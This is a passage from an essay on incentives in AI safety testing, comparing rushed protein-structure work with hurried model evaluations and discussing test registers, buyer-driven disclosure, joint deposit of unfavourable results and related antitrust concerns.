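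Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins are simply harder to study by looking at publicly funded groups whose mission is to cover as many different proteins as possible. These groups care less about being first and deposited about a fifth of the structures, according to a summary for SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. Structures of more promising proteins were lower in quality, but the drop was smaller for these groups than for other scientists, which suggests that competition explains at least part of it. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and make fewer checks on a project they believed was very competitive.

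Later teams repaired most of the damage, but a typical new structure cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Hasty safety tests could do more lasting harm. If hurried testers find no danger, a company may release the model before a second team has finished testing it. Hurried testers are also more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist, because it takes time to find the prompts that bring it out. Ginsparg sees a fear of public embarrassment in preprint authors, but that fear may not prevent hasty testing, since structural biologists' work also becomes public and they still cut corners.

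A register could reduce the rush by releasing all the early tests of a model on the same day, so that finishing a week sooner would earn no extra credit. Some journals already try to protect the runner-up by promising to consider a paper for a set period after a rival publishes first. Hill and Stein describe this practice but do not measure whether it reduces rushing.

### Making bad results worth depositing

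Researchers can also earn credit for finding faults. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Anthropic publicises the software flaws that its models discover. These examples show that people will readily report problems in somebody else's product, but there is much less evidence that credit persuades companies to report problems in their own. OPERA's physicists found and announced their own errors, but they had no product to sell.

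Buyers and insurers could demand the records instead. In theory, they might not need to, because of a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four companies have tested their models for some danger and know that their scores are 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent, where lower is safer. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each company has the average score, 40. The companies with 10 and 30 then gain by publishing. Buyers now assume that the other two average 60, so the company with 50 publishes as well, and everyone can work out that the last company has the worst score.

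Pressure from buyers can lead developers to deposit unfavourable results only if buyers know that the test took place and can trust the published scores. Without a register of planned tests, a company with a bad result can say that it never ran the test. Buyers must also care about the result. A business that wants a model for its accounts may not mind that the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, but an insurer would mind if it had to pay for the harm.

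Journals in structural biology made deposits a condition of publication, and biologists complied, so a demand like this can work. Buyers and insurers have not yet shown that they would be as strict as the journals were.

Rivals could also agree to deposit unfavourable results together, so that none of them suffered alone for being candid. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining losses, but neither set of figures was embarrassing, so this is weak evidence that developers would do the same with bad safety results.

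Such an agreement could also bring legal trouble, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

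The suit is about slowing development, whereas companies could publish finished safety results without agreeing on when to release anything. Sharing notice of future training runs would be riskier, because rivals could use it to coordinate their schedules. Each company could instead send its notices to an outside register that kept them sealed until the model came out. A legal duty to file would largely avoid the problem, because companies obeying the same law need not agree on anything with one another.
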